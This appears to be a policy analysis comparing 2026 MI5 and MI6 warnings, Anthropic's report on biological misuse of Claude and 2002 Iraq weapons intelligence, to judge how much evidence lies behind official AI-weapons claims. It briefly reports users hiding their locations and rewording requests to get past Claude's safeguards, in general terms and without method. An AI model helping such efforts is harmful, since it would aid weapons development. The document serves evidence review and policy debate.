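Metreweli's speech in Qatar was mainly about cyber-attacks. She told the world to prepare for "a period of broad, complex cyber disruption ahead", and Al-Monitor's *UK spy chief urges collective action over AI 'peril'* (2026) presents her as the latest figure to call for better cybersecurity. According to Inquisitr's *MI6 chief Blaise Metreweli warns of 'potentially catastrophic risks' from AI* (2026), the risks she said MI6 was tracking included chemical, biological and autonomous weapons that "rogue actors" might develop with AI, as well as attacks on national infrastructure and on the cryptography that protects the global economy.

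Most of the headlines used the phrase "potentially catastrophic risks", although the Associated Press' *British spy chief warns of AI's 'catastrophic risks' and cyber disruption ahead* (2026) omits "potentially". "Catastrophic" describes how bad an event would be, not how likely it is. "Tracking" a risk does not imply a known plot, because an agency can track a risk for years without finding anyone acting on it.

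It is also unclear whom the head of MI6 meant by "rogue actors", the term in Inquisitr's account. It could cover terrorists, criminals, a rogue state or a scientist working alone. Corbett (2026), in *MI6 tracking ‘potentially catastrophic risks’ linked to AI*, wrote that AI could "speed up the development of chemical weapons", which fits a state that already has a programme better than a beginner who has nothing to speed up. EconoTimes' *MI6 Chief Warns AI May Help Rogue Actors Develop Chemical Weapons* (2026) describes AI as helping with the development itself. Its headline mentions only chemical weapons, but the article also lists biological and autonomous ones.

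Press reports of the speech mention no case, group or test behind the warning about weapons. Metreweli was more specific on another subject, blaming Russia for a fake transcript of a call involving the French president, Emmanuel Macron. She may have had no comparable example for weapons, or none she could release. The transcript was already public, so she only had to say who was behind it, while a weapons case would probably have come from a secret source.

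Metreweli indicated one source of MI6's understanding when she said, "We're with the labs, we are alive to the algorithms," as quoted by Inquisitr. If "the labs" are the AI companies, part of what MI6 knows comes from the same firms whose reports the public can already read. The speech also had a diplomatic purpose. Metreweli said Britain would use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a global agreement on AI, and The Jerusalem Post's *UK MI6 spy chief warns of AI threats* reports that she called for urgent security mechanisms. People who ask for an agreement tend to stress the danger it would address, though her diplomatic purpose is no reason to think she exaggerated.

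### What Anthropic disclosed in September

The most detailed public account of people using AI for possible weapons work in 2026 came from a company, Anthropic. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes five biological cases. According to Kaelber's *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (2026), users in all five hid their countries while asking Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins.

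In the best-known case, from May 2026, a scientist asked Claude for help with a grant application for research that would make a mosquito-borne virus more harmful. Scientists also do such work, called gain-of-function research, to develop vaccines. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Claude's safeguards blocked the request. Anthropic could tell that a military research institute would carry out the work. "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised," Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, told the New York Times. Volz reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the company could not determine whether any of the research was legitimate and had shut it down as a precaution.

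Combs (2026), in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, quotes Anthropic as saying that people had used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Others described the misuse less carefully. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* says that researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons". Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who reviewed the report before its release, saw "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers". Weber may have drawn on long experience of such programmes, but Klein, who had the account records, would not describe the users that way.

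The concealment is suspicious, but less so than it first appears. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in some countries, so any scientist there who wants to use it has to hide their location, whether they study vaccines or weapons. Anthropic also reported that the purpose of the research was hidden, which is stronger evidence, but a legitimate researcher whose questions kept triggering the safeguards would also have a reason to reword them. The military institute is stronger evidence than either kind of concealment, but it still wouldn't be proof, because armies also fund research on protecting soldiers from disease.

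| | McCallum, MI5 | Metreweli, MI6 | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the danger? | Terrorists | "Rogue actors" | Scientists who hid their countries |
| What had the speaker or company observed? | Terrorists trying to use AI for reconnaissance and attack methods | No weapons case in press reports | Five cases of biological research |
| Was anyone trying to make a CBRN weapon? | Not claimed | Not claimed | Not established |
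| How much case detail is public? | None | None | Number of cases, period, nature of the work, one military link |

Anthropic also withheld a good deal. Volz reported that it did not name the researchers, their institutions or their countries. Its section on conventional weapons, however, gives the country in all six cases, including one in which a group in Yemen test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success. The company therefore decided what to withhold subject by subject, and it withheld more in biology because it was unsure of the users' aims.

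A company can be open about such cases more easily than MI5 can. Anthropic was reporting what it had seen on its own service, so it had no informant to protect, and it had already banned the accounts. MI5 has sources to protect and may have cases before the courts. But the September report shows that it is possible to publish the number of cases, their general nature and what remains uncertain without naming anyone or explaining how to make a weapon. McCallum could have told the public roughly how many people he meant by "terrorists".

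The company's evidence also has weaknesses. Anthropic chose the cases and wrote that they "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it had found. Without the total number of biology conversations, nobody can work out how rare such cases are. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and it is good publicity to report that its safeguards catch dangerous people, though not that its product attracts them. The company can see only what happens on its own service. One user in China, who was building military targeting software with Claude, also ran another model on an internal network, where no company would have seen what it was asked.

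Anthropic's five cases are consistent with McCallum's reported view that the worst misuse has yet to happen, because they involved scientists rather than terrorists and nobody has shown that the scientists were trying to make a weapon. But the cases make it harder to believe that nobody has tried, which is the broadest reading of his view. Anthropic shares intelligence with authorities when it thinks this is appropriate, so MI5 may have known more about the cases than the public did.

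### Terrorists, or people who already know how

The day after McCallum's speech, the Guardian published an explainer on how realistic the danger was. Its science editor, Ian Sample, consulted specialists including Filippa Lentzos of King's College London and Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins University. Lentzos thought well-resourced groups and states were the more immediate concern. She argued that people still needed expertise and that AI "amplifies expertise that is already there", as Constantin quoted her. Information was only part of the problem, and know-how, materials, equipment and delivery remained big barriers.

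The trial with 153 beginners supports her view so far, since nearly all of them failed to complete the core tasks with or without AI. A state laboratory already has trained staff, equipment and a legal way to buy most supplies. If it lacks only the answer to a hard scientific question, a model that provides it removes the last obstacle.

Anthropic's account of its own safeguards is consistent with this. In 2025 the company aimed them mostly at novices who might recreate known weapons, because tests showed that its models were far from able to help sophisticated users with dangerous research. It tightened them once newer models could assist with complex science. All five biology cases appear to involve people with scientific training. This supports Lentzos less than it seems to, because a report limited to notable and novel cases would omit beginners whose clumsy requests the safeguards refused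 at once.

McCallum and Lentzos may disagree less than the comparison suggests. McCallum named the misuse that concerned him most, which depends on how bad it would be, while Lentzos was talking about which danger is nearer. States also have reasons for restraint that a terrorist group may lack, including fear of retaliation and of infecting their own people. A state could therefore be the first to benefit from AI and still be less likely than a terrorist group to release a pathogen.

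If she is right that the nearer danger lies in foreign laboratories, the most important intelligence for AITAC will come from agencies that work abroad, but neither MI6 nor Defence Intelligence is among the contributors Constantin lists.

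## Iraq in 2002: a published weapons assessment later compared with the secret one

Outsiders can compare what governments published about Iraq's weapons with the secret intelligence behind it, which they cannot yet do for AI and weapons. In autumn 2002 the American and British governments each published a paper on Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes, and in March 2003 they invaded the country. Investigators then found only a small number of chemical weapons, all from before 1991. In July 2004 inquiries in both countries reported on what the secret versions of the papers had contained.

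Staff for the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) obtained more than 30,000 pages of documents and interviewed over 200 people. In Britain, a Committee of Privy Counsellors chaired by Lord Butler compared the assessments of the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) with the intelligence reports they were based on. Its *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), known as the Butler Review, concluded that Iraq had meant to resume its programmes one day but had no "significant - if any - stocks" of chemical or biological weapons fit for use. The review quoted the secret assessments at length, but the government made clear that it would not treat this as a precedent, so there is no assurance of similar disclosures about AI.

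### What the American public did not read

A National Intelligence Estimate is the American intelligence agencies' joint judgement on a subject, with footnotes for any agency that disagrees. Senators asked for one on Iraq in September 2002, during the debate about going to war, and the agencies finished it in under three weeks, on 1 October. Three days later the CIA released the public version, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002). Officials had started the public paper in May for another purpose, then filled its summary with declassified judgements from the secret estimate.

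The White House released part of the secret assessment in July 2003, according to the National Security Archive. An Australian parliamentary inquiry then reprinted the extracts and underlined what had been missing from the public paper of October 2002. The table compares that paper with the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002).

| Subject | Secret estimate | Public paper |
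|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons programme | "We judge that all key aspects" are active | "All key aspects" are active |
| Chemical stockpile | "Although we have little specific information", probably 100 to 500 tonnes | "Probably" a few hundred tonnes |
| Aluminium tubes Iraq was trying to buy | Department of Energy: "probably are not part of the program" to enrich uranium | "Some believe" the tubes are for conventional weapons |
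| Drones | Air Force intelligence "does not agree" that their main purpose is chemical or biological attack | "Most analysts believe" they are probably for biological attack |
| Gaps in knowledge | "We lack specific information on many key aspects" | Iraq's "vigorous concealment efforts" have kept the information hidden |

The last row may be the worst case, because the CIA turned an admission of ignorance into an accusation against Iraq.

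The official in charge of the published paper told the Senate Intelligence Committee that "we judge" was missing because he had asked his staff to avoid "we" for reasons of style. He did not know whether the paper would carry an agency's name, and without a named author "we" would refer to nobody. He also thought the heading "Key Judgments" made the status of the claims clear. He may well have been sincere, but the edit still made opinions read as facts. A 1998 public paper on the same subject had used "we" only once but still conveyed uncertainty with words such as "probably" and "apparently".

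Officials hid the dispute over the tubes because they feared that if they published the view that the tubes were for rockets, Iraq would learn that this was a believable cover story. But the dispute was what readers most needed to know about. The four agencies that analysed every kind of intelligence on the tubes split evenly over whether they were for uranium enrichment. The Department of Energy, which had the nuclear experts, was one of the two doubters. The claim that "most" specialists believed the tubes were for enrichment was true only if the count included two agencies that mainly collect intelligence.

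The public paper also added the words "including potentially against the US Homeland" after a list of ways in which Iraq could deliver biological weapons. In the secret estimate, analysts had linked such attacks to a regime that feared for its survival or wanted revenge, and had low confidence in their judgement about whether Iraq would attempt them.

### Errors in the secret version

The public paper would still have been wrong if it had included every caveat from the secret estimate. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that most of the major judgements in that estimate "either overstated, or were not supported by, the underlying intelligence reporting". The agencies had listed their claim that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons among their high-confidence judgements, but a confidence rating reflects only the analysts' opinion of their own evidence. Tenet (2003), in *Statement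 by Director of Central Intelligence George J. Tenet*, defended the estimate five months after the invasion: "We stand by the judgments in the NIE."

One cause was "layering", the committee's term for building judgements on earlier judgements and losing track of the doubts. Analysts had seen a particular tanker truck, a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity, and inferred that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons in spring 2002. That inference became the main basis for the claims that Iraq had restarted chemical weapons production and held up to 500 tonnes.

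To use invented figures, suppose each of those three steps (from the truck to weapons activity, from activity to a shipment, and from a shipment to new production) has a 70% chance of being right if the previous one is. American analysts would call each step "likely", but the chance that all three are right is 0.7³, or about 34%, which they would call "unlikely". Other evidence could raise that figure, but a reader who sees only the final claim cannot tell that it needs that support.

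There were also few sources. The claim about the biological programme depended mainly on reports of mobile production units, most of which came from one informant, code-named Curve Ball, whom American intelligence officers could not question directly. British intelligence also got most of its reporting on mobile units from one man, through a foreign partner service, and could not question him until after the war. That man appears to have been Curve Ball too, so a reader in 2002 who took the agreement between London and Washington as independent confirmation was probably mistaken.

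Analysts also explained away the lack of evidence. When UN inspectors returned in November 2002 and found no active programmes, many analysts attributed this to the inspectors' inexperience and Iraqi deception. They also treated Iraq's use of front companies as a sign of guilt, although Iraq used them to import legitimate goods too.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) reprints a comparison that the think tank made in January 2004 using UN inspectors' findings. Its researchers thought the sharper tone of the October 2002 estimate "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence from policymakers. The Senate committee, which had far more access, found no evidence that officials had pressed analysts to change their judgements on weapons. But in a 2008 speech in the Congressional Record, Senator John Rockefeller said a later committee report had found that the administration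 "repeatedly presented intelligence as fact" when it was unsubstantiated.

### The British dossier and the 45 minutes

The British government published its dossier on 24 September 2002, on the authority of the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) and with a foreword by Prime Minister Tony Blair. In March the JIC had called its intelligence "sporadic and patchy" and judged that Iraq "may retain some stocks" of chemical agents. By September the published judgement was that Iraq had "continued to produce chemical and biological agents".

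New reports account for part of the change. But the JIC's secret assessment of 9 September still contained conditions that the dossier lacked. One, quoted in Salon (2004), was that production of two nerve agents would be "heavily dependent on hidden stocks of precursors", the chemicals needed to make them, and nobody knew how large those stocks were.

One report that gave the drafters confidence arrived in mid-September from what MI6 called "a new source on trial". MI6 withdrew the report in July 2003, and the man who had supposedly supplied the information denied ever doing so. Managers had kept a report, apparently this one, from the Defence Intelligence experts best able to judge it, to protect the source. The Committee of Privy Counsellors also found that two main sources had supplied about two-thirds of MI6's reports on Iraq's chemical and biological weapons in 2002, and that much of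 what one of them passed on was open to serious doubt. Two other main sources, whose reports had been less worrying, were still considered reliable after the war.

The most famous claim in the dossier was that Iraq could deploy some of these weapons within 45 minutes of an order. Pullinger's *What the Butler said* (2004) explains that the intelligence referred only to battlefield weapons. The dossier did not specify this, so a reader could imagine long-range missiles. The JIC assessment it summarised had been just as vague. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (2004) reports that Butler's committee thought the claim should not have appeared in that form, and noted the suspicion that officials had included it for its "eye-catching character". MI6 later said that the report behind the claim had "come into question".

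Butler found no deliberate distortion. In a passage quoted in the Iraq Inquiry's 2016 report, his committee wrote that the dossier's judgements went to "the outer limits of the intelligence available", though not beyond them. The later inquiry was more critical of the foreword, in which Blair called Iraq a "current and serious threat". According to The Conversation's *Chilcot scolds Britain's intelligence community for its role in the Iraq war*, the inquiry judged this to be Blair's own belief and not the JIC's view.

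### What Britain changed

The government accepted Butler's conclusions and listed its reforms in the UK Government's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2005):

- JIC assessments would carry an "Assessment Base" box describing the extent and depth of the evidence.
- If the committee could not agree, its chairman would record the dissent on the face of the assessment.
- A permanent team would challenge draft assessments.
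- A senior MI6 officer would oversee the quality of sources full time.
- Technical experts would find it easier to get access to sensitive reports.
- Future publications would separate the government's case from the JIC's assessment.

The government also created a professional head for intelligence analysts, the forerunner of the PHIA office that sets British standards today. In the United States, the intelligence failure over Iraq helped shape the analytic standards in Directive 203.

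Most of these reforms improve what ministers read. The box on the evidence, for instance, goes on the secret assessment, and none of the listed reforms requires public assessments to include one. The October 2023 assessment of generative AI has no such box.

Butler's advice may also explain why the 2023 assessment names no agency. His committee thought it had been a mistake to publish the dossier in the JIC's name, because this put more weight on the intelligence than it could bear. It suggested that a government could instead write such papers itself, have the JIC clear the intelligence, and acknowledge using intelligence without attributing the text to the JIC. The 2023 assessment resembles such a paper, although it is not publicly known whether the JIC cleared it. This arrangement keeps analysts out of political arguments but makes it harder for readers to know whose judgement they are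 reading.

### How far Iraq is a guide to AI

According to an article in a CIA journal, Butler found that most causes of the failure were specific to Iraq. This is partly right. Analysts had spent a decade watching one ruler, Saddam Hussein, who had built such weapons and lied about them. They were asking whether one state had hidden stocks, which an invading army could eventually check. AI assessments concern an unknown number of possible attackers and how AI changes what they can do. There may never be a comparable check on these assessments, so a mistaken one could go uncorrected for much longer.

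Outsiders can, however, measure part of the AI problem. Anyone with enough money and volunteers can test whether a chatbot helps beginners in a laboratory, as the trial with 153 participants did. Outside measurement is not enough if analysts have already decided how to interpret it, as they had with the UN inspectors' work in Iraq. But inspectors needed Iraq's permission to enter, while researchers can repeat a test of an AI model in several countries and argue about the results in public.

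Nobody can run such a test on what attackers want, so the lessons of Iraq apply most strongly to claims about people. When the head of MI5 says that terrorists have tried to exploit AI, readers cannot know whether his evidence is one doubtful informant or thirty seized laptops. Concealment by Iraqi front companies, or by the scientists who hid their countries from Anthropic, is also weak evidence of a weapons programme.

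In 2002 the public papers were firmer than the secret ones, but with AI the public version could be the more cautious one. The published AI assessments are full of "could" and "has the potential to", and most of the added certainty has come from politicians and reporters. Officials worried about information hazards might even make a public text vaguer than the secret one.

Governments have underestimated weapons threats as well as exaggerated them, including in Iraq. The analysts of 2002 were partly correcting for earlier errors, having underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991 and failed to detect the plot behind the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Committee of Privy Counsellors noticed that over-reaction to past mistakes had also influenced British assessments. Dismissing warnings about AI because of Iraq is a similar over-correction.

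The consequences of a false alarm also differ. The Iraq papers supported a war, while the AI papers have mostly supported testing, safeguards and international talks. Officials can reasonably test a model on less evidence than they would need to invade a country, provided they admit how little evidence they have.

The agencies did not show the 2002 estimate to outside experts before approving it. A senior official told the Senate committee that outsiders would only have been "an amen chorus", because "there was nobody out there with different views". Specialists disagree in print about AI and biological weapons, so officials could not give the same reason for skipping outside review of an assessment on that subject.

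## Where the documents agree, where they differ and what evidence they show

Between 2023 and 2026, governments wrote, commissioned or backed at least thirteen documents and speeches that bear on AI and CBRN weapons.

| Document | Actors named | Weapon types | What AI changes | Obstacles that remain | Probability term | Evidence shown | Evidence withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK assessment, October 2023 | Non-state violent actors | Chemical, biological, radiological | Helps assemble knowledge; may speed the fall of barriers | Supply chains, tacit knowledge | "Almost certainly", for supply chains as an obstacle | None on weapons | Sources, cases, confidence |
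| UK discussion paper, October 2023 | Less sophisticated actors | Chemical, biological | Tailored scientific advice | Laboratory work | "Almost certainly", for barriers in general | Mostly open research | None known |
| US threat assessment, March 2024 | None for AI | Chemical | "New chemical weapons" as a side effect | None | None | None | Unknown |
| US homeland security report, April 2024 | "Malign actors" | Mainly chemical, biological | Access to information and remote laboratories | Laboratory access, unreliable models | None | Expert opinion | Any intelligence used |
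| US security memorandum, October 2024 | None for CBRN weapons | All four | Risks that "could emerge" | None | None for CBRN weapons | None | Annex, test results |
| International AI Safety Report, January 2025 | Experts, novices | Mainly chemical, biological | Better plans and instructions | Nuclear and radiological materials | None | Company tests, open research | "Much of the relevant research" |
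| National Academies, March 2025 | None | Biological | Toxin design | Data, physical production | None | Open research | None (no secret access) |
| China's framework, September 2025 | None reported | Nuclear, chemical, biological | Spreads weapons knowledge | None reported | None reported | Reasoning about training data | Unknown |
| AISI report, December 2025 | None | Mainly biological | Better written plans and troubleshooting | Some design tasks | None | Test scores | Model names, tasks, size of studies |
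| International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | Experts, novices | Mainly chemical, biological | Advice, including "some kinds" of tacit knowledge | Materials, to an uncertain degree | None | Company tests, open research | Company data, states' use of AI |
| US threat assessment, March 2026 | States, but not in connection with AI | All four, but not in connection with AI | "Weapons and systems design", type unspecified | None | None | None | Unknown |
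| MI5 speech, October 2026 | Terrorists | Biological | Could "change the stakes" | None reported | None reported | A statement that MI5 caught terrorists trying to use AI | Number and nature of cases |
| MI6 speech at the Doha Forum | "Rogue actors" | Chemical, biological | Weapons development | None reported | None reported | None reported | Any cases |

### Beginners, trained groups or states

British officials wrote about non-state attackers in 2023, and the head of MI5 was still most worried about terrorists in 2026. In between, American officials mostly did not specify the kind of attacker, so officials' focus did not shift steadily from one kind to another.

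The public evidence changed more than the warnings did. OpenAI's finding that its models could help experts and Anthropic's five biological cases drew attention to trained scientists, but McCallum still put terrorists first.

American intelligence agencies publicly name states that they think could produce biological weapons, but they don't mention AI in those passages. Officials who connect AI with such weapons hardly ever name a state. There is no public official answer, for example, on whether AI helps North Korea's biologists.

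*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, gives a fuller list of who might cause harm: states, well-funded groups, skilled individuals or small cells, and researchers who do so by accident. It argues that states already have the information they need, so AI matters to them mainly if design software makes new kinds of weapon possible. It also cites the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which in 2024 expected the largest near-term gains for "somewhat capable groups", meaning people with some scientific background who are not leading experts.

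If the think tank is right, the best-known trials studied the wrong people, because they recruited beginners. But there is little public evidence from laboratories to test its forecast.

Specialists pay the subject more attention than they used to. CGSR (2026), a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reported after a workshop that the overlap of AI and biology had gone from a "boutique issue" to "center stage" in two years. The US intelligence community's annual assessment, published a month earlier, did not connect AI with CBRN weapons. The increased attention doesn't prove that the danger has grown, but it makes it less likely that the agencies are publicly silent because nobody has thought of the question.

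### How much help, and how likely an attack

None of the thirteen documents gives a probability for an AI-enabled CBRN attack, even a rough one in words, or attaches a confidence level to a judgement about AI and these weapons. In 2023, British officials used their firmest terms about barriers rather than attacks.

Only AISI gave a figure for uplift from its own work, the 4.7 times higher odds of writing a feasible protocol. Other figures come from outside government. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. They also describe an exercise from Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in which a team of general biologists designed a protocol for a beneficial purpose in about 16 hours with the model's help. Expert graders estimated that the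 same work could have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

Assuming eight-hour workdays, that would make the team 20 to 48 times faster. However, the graders only estimated how long the work would take without AI, and no comparison group did it. The team also produced a design on paper, not a laboratory result.

These figures measure different things (the odds of success, accuracy and speed), so nobody can average them into a single estimate of uplift. None of them shows that a user could make anything. The main public figure on that question is still the ratio of 0.79 from the trial with 153 beginners, and its interval is wide enough to include both a large benefit and a large handicap.

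In the same system card, Anthropic rated the remaining risk of catastrophe from novel chemical or biological weapons as "low, but higher than for any previous model, and with significant uncertainty". That rating is specific enough to dispute, unlike the governments' phrase "has the potential to". It is strange that governments make less specific claims than a company with a product to sell.

### What access to secrets has added

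Most of the official statements make points that were already in the open research: AI makes knowledge easier to find, getting materials and doing the practical work are still hard, and progress is fast. The clearest exception is McCallum's statement that MI5 has caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their attacks, which the public could not have learned from scientific journals.

Evidence about users now comes from AI companies as well as intelligence agencies. Besides Anthropic's cases, Google has reported one person who tried to create a guide to developing a biological weapon, according to *Trump-Xi Summit*, an article by Nathan Paxton for the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Paxton adds that Anthropic's safeguards did not stop everything. In one case, Claude gave a user information because the research was explicitly about weakening a pathogen, which scientists do to make vaccines.

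It is unclear whether the agencies know much more than they publish, and former officials have not settled the question. Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall was President Biden's homeland security adviser and presumably saw the relevant intelligence, but when her report mentions other countries' biological weapons programmes, it cites public sources, including ODNI's own annual assessment.

The documents also agree partly because they draw on each other. The British discussion paper of 2023 relied heavily on a report by the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues cite what appears to be the same report, along with a warning from the US Department of Homeland Security that rested mainly on expert opinion. National Defense University's *A Framework for Biological Weapons Deterrence* (2026), which a Pentagon agency sponsored, opens with the 2024 threat assessment's sentence about advances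 that "could enable" novel biological threats, and its next paragraph refers to a "rapidly expanding array of biothreats".

A reader who treats these publications as independent sources will count some of the same experts two or three times. None of this is improper, and later writers also had other evidence. But judgements about Iraq were also built on earlier judgements, without carrying over their doubts, and turned out to be wrong.

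### What needs to stay secret

Governments have good reasons to hide most of what they know about adversaries' programmes and intentions. If the United States announced that a particular foreign laboratory was using AI to design toxins, that laboratory would start looking for the leak. Even acknowledging that it had intelligence on the subject would be a clue. But the 2026 assessment already names three countries that "probably" can produce traditional biological agents, so the agencies could add a sentence on whether states in general are using AI for such work. They could give the likelihood, their confidence and any dissent, as they did for the origin of COVID-19.

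They could also disclose whether the judgement rests on intelligence reporting or on reasoning, which would help readers because the two call for different kinds of doubt. Disclosing this for states as a group is safer than for one country, since a government that learned there was no reporting on it would know that its concealment was working.

The case for secrecy is strongest for weapons design knowledge, which the public doesn't need to judge whether officials have done their job. Officials could publish which types of weapon they have tested models on, when the tests took place and how many specialists took part. The date alone would be useful, because a reassuring result from 2024 means little for a model released in 2026.

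In **model test results**, the questions and the scores of named models could help an attacker, but the number of participants, the success rate in each group and the margin of error could not. AISI could add all three to its 4.7 figure now. Governments could also publish some scores after a company has withdrawn the model. That would not work for open models, because people keep the copies they have downloaded.

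**Investigations** need secrecy mainly while they are under way, when details might warn a suspect or prejudice a trial, although informants may need protection for much longer. MI5 already publishes figures about other threats:

- It and the police had disrupted 19 late-stage attack plots since the start of 2020, according to Counter Terror Business' *MI5 director general gives annual threat update*, which covers the 2025 speech.
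- The number of people it investigated for possibly working for a hostile state had risen by 35% in a year, as Paton Walsh (2025), in *'A new era'*, reported from the same speech.
- Operations connected to Iran had led to more than 50 arrests in Britain, Reuters reported in 2026.

In 2026, McCallum described the case of a radicalised 13-year-old in Britain, which gave MI5 information that helped another country prevent a lethal attack (Anadolu, *UK faces rising threat from far-right terrorism, warns MI5 chief*). That description reveals more than a count of investigations in which someone asked a chatbot about CBRN weapons. If the count were one, the suspect might recognise himself, but MI5 could avoid that by writing "fewer than five".

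**This public judgement is invented**, but officials could write something like it:

> We judge it highly unlikely that terrorists will carry out a biological attack with significant help from AI before the end of 2028. Our confidence is low, because we rely mainly on published tests and have few reports about terrorists' own work. One agency thinks such an attack is unlikely rather than highly unlikely. Since 2024, fewer than five investigations have involved someone asking an AI model about biological weapons.

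Nobody could use this to make a weapon or identify an informant. One drawback is that terrorists would learn that the agencies have few reports about them. Officials may also dislike it because everyone could see if it turned out to be wrong.

### Possible or plausible

In *Possible Is Not Plausible* (2026), April Arnold and Al Mauroni argue that American policy on weapons of mass destruction follows imagined disasters instead of evidence. They think the discussion has become "so fantastical as to be unserious". They fear that concern about AI-enabled bioweapons draws attention away from attacks already happening, such as Russia's use of chemical weapons in Ukraine. Arnold has worked on arms control for 15 years and Mauroni on chemical and biological defence for 40.

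Arnold and Mauroni blame this partly on the loss of people who knew the subject. Congress ended a yearly report on countering the spread of weapons of mass destruction in 2013, the Pentagon closed an advisory committee in 2019, and a series of military conferences stopped after 2023. They argue that speculation by outsiders has replaced that expertise. They want officials to test the assumptions behind each scenario and use more historical data.

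Some of that data is at risk because in 2024 the US government stopped funding the University of Maryland's database on violent non-state groups and CBRN weapons. The team still collects information but can no longer afford to maintain the database. This matters as much to anyone estimating uplift as it does to the sceptics, because the estimate has to start from how often people attempt such attacks, and how often they succeed, without AI.

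The criticism applies more to company leaders and headline writers than to the official documents, whose language is mostly vague but not fantastical. The 2024 American threat assessment mentions AI-generated chemical weapons in a few words and devotes a separate passage to real chemical attacks, which is the order of priority that Arnold and Mauroni recommend.

The best reply to arguments from historical data is that past attackers did not have AI, so the data cannot show its effect. A policy that waits for AI-enabled attacks before acting cannot prevent the first ones. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, wants governments to build defences before AI-enabled bioweapons capabilities become "undeniably advanced—or worse, demonstrably effective".

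The past may also mislead because, as Sherwood-Randall and colleagues point out, the people most able to make biological weapons have mostly been the least willing to use them. If AI gives many more people that ability, this protection weakens even if nobody becomes more malicious. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that 10,000 people could make such a weapon and one in a million of them would want to use it. The expected number of dangerous people would be 0.01. If 10 million people had the ability and the same share wanted to use it, the expected number would be 10.

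Sherwood-Randall and colleagues use the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo as their historical example. The cult had members with scientific training and tried several times to use biological weapons, but failed. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues think current AI could plausibly have supplied the knowledge it lacked. That may be right, but it is a guess about one group, and the argument about numbers works only if AI gives people the ability. The largest laboratory trial so far has not shown that it does this for beginners.

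Arnold and Mauroni are right that possible and plausible are different, but their article gives no rule for deciding when a possible danger has become plausible. The National Academies' "if-then" approach provides part of such a rule. Both sides could name in advance a result that would change their minds, such as a trial in which most beginners with AI finish the core tasks and few beginners without it do.

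### Preparing before the evidence is in

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues call their strategy "deterrence by resilience". A country would detect outbreaks early, trace where they came from, and produce tests and treatments quickly. Attackers would then expect to achieve less, so they would have less reason to try. The plan would also require advanced AI models to be tested for biological risks before release.

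Part of the researchers' case rests on scenarios, which leaves it open to Arnold and Mauroni's criticism. In January 2026 the researchers asked scientists, officials and biosecurity specialists for "reasonable worst-case scenarios" and received more than forty. Experts rated a shortlist for impact and for probability by 2030. The chapter describes three composite scenarios, in which lone attackers release a virus, a hostile state spreads a slow-acting disease, and terrorists attack crops. It describes the first as closest to what is technically feasible today but omits the probability ratings, so readers can't tell whether the experts gave it a 1% or a 30% chance. The researchers do caution that scenarios are not predictions.

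Their review of uplift studies is also incomplete. It covers a 2024 RAND exercise that found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without AI, a laboratory pilot with ten people, and the computer-based study with the 4.16 figure, but it leaves out the trial with 153 beginners. The review's conclusion that hands-on skills are still a significant barrier nevertheless fits that trial well. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), which also favours stronger defences, states more confidently that language models now give "meaningful technical guidance" throughout the engineering of a pathogen. Written tests measure guidance, so this claim also concerns the part of the problem where AI is known to do well.

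The Belfer Center's strongest argument hardly depends on AI, because natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents happen anyway. The International Monetary Fund estimated that COVID-19 cost the world economy about $13.8 trillion through 2024. To illustrate with invented probabilities, suppose the chance of an equally costly natural pandemic is 1% a year, and AI misuse adds 0.1 percentage points. The expected loss would be $138 billion a year from natural pandemics and $13.8 billion from AI misuse.

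| Measure | Saving per year if AI adds no risk | Saving per year if AI adds 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|
| Early detection that cuts the losses from any pandemic by a tenth | $13.8 billion | $15.2 billion |
| A rule that halves the risk from AI misuse and has no other effect | Nothing | $6.9 billion |

The detection system is therefore worth having even if the AI danger is imaginary, provided it costs less than $13.8 billion a year. The value of the rule on AI misuse, however, depends entirely on the disputed risk.

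The best objection to the Belfer Center is that it groups measures with very different levels of support. Wastewater monitoring and faster clinical trials are worth having whatever AI can do, but rules for AI developers need to be justified by evidence about AI. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日*, a Japanese-language article, reports that quite a few scientists think current safeguards are sufficient. Those scientists could still support most of the public health spending.

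### When another government is listening

Paxton's argument for the Nuclear Threat Initiative holds even if AI gives attackers little help. Because biological research has so many peaceful uses, outsiders can learn almost nothing about a country's intentions from the tools it uses, and governments have to guess. Paxton draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that leaders tend to assume the worst of rivals and that suspicion in one area spreads to others.

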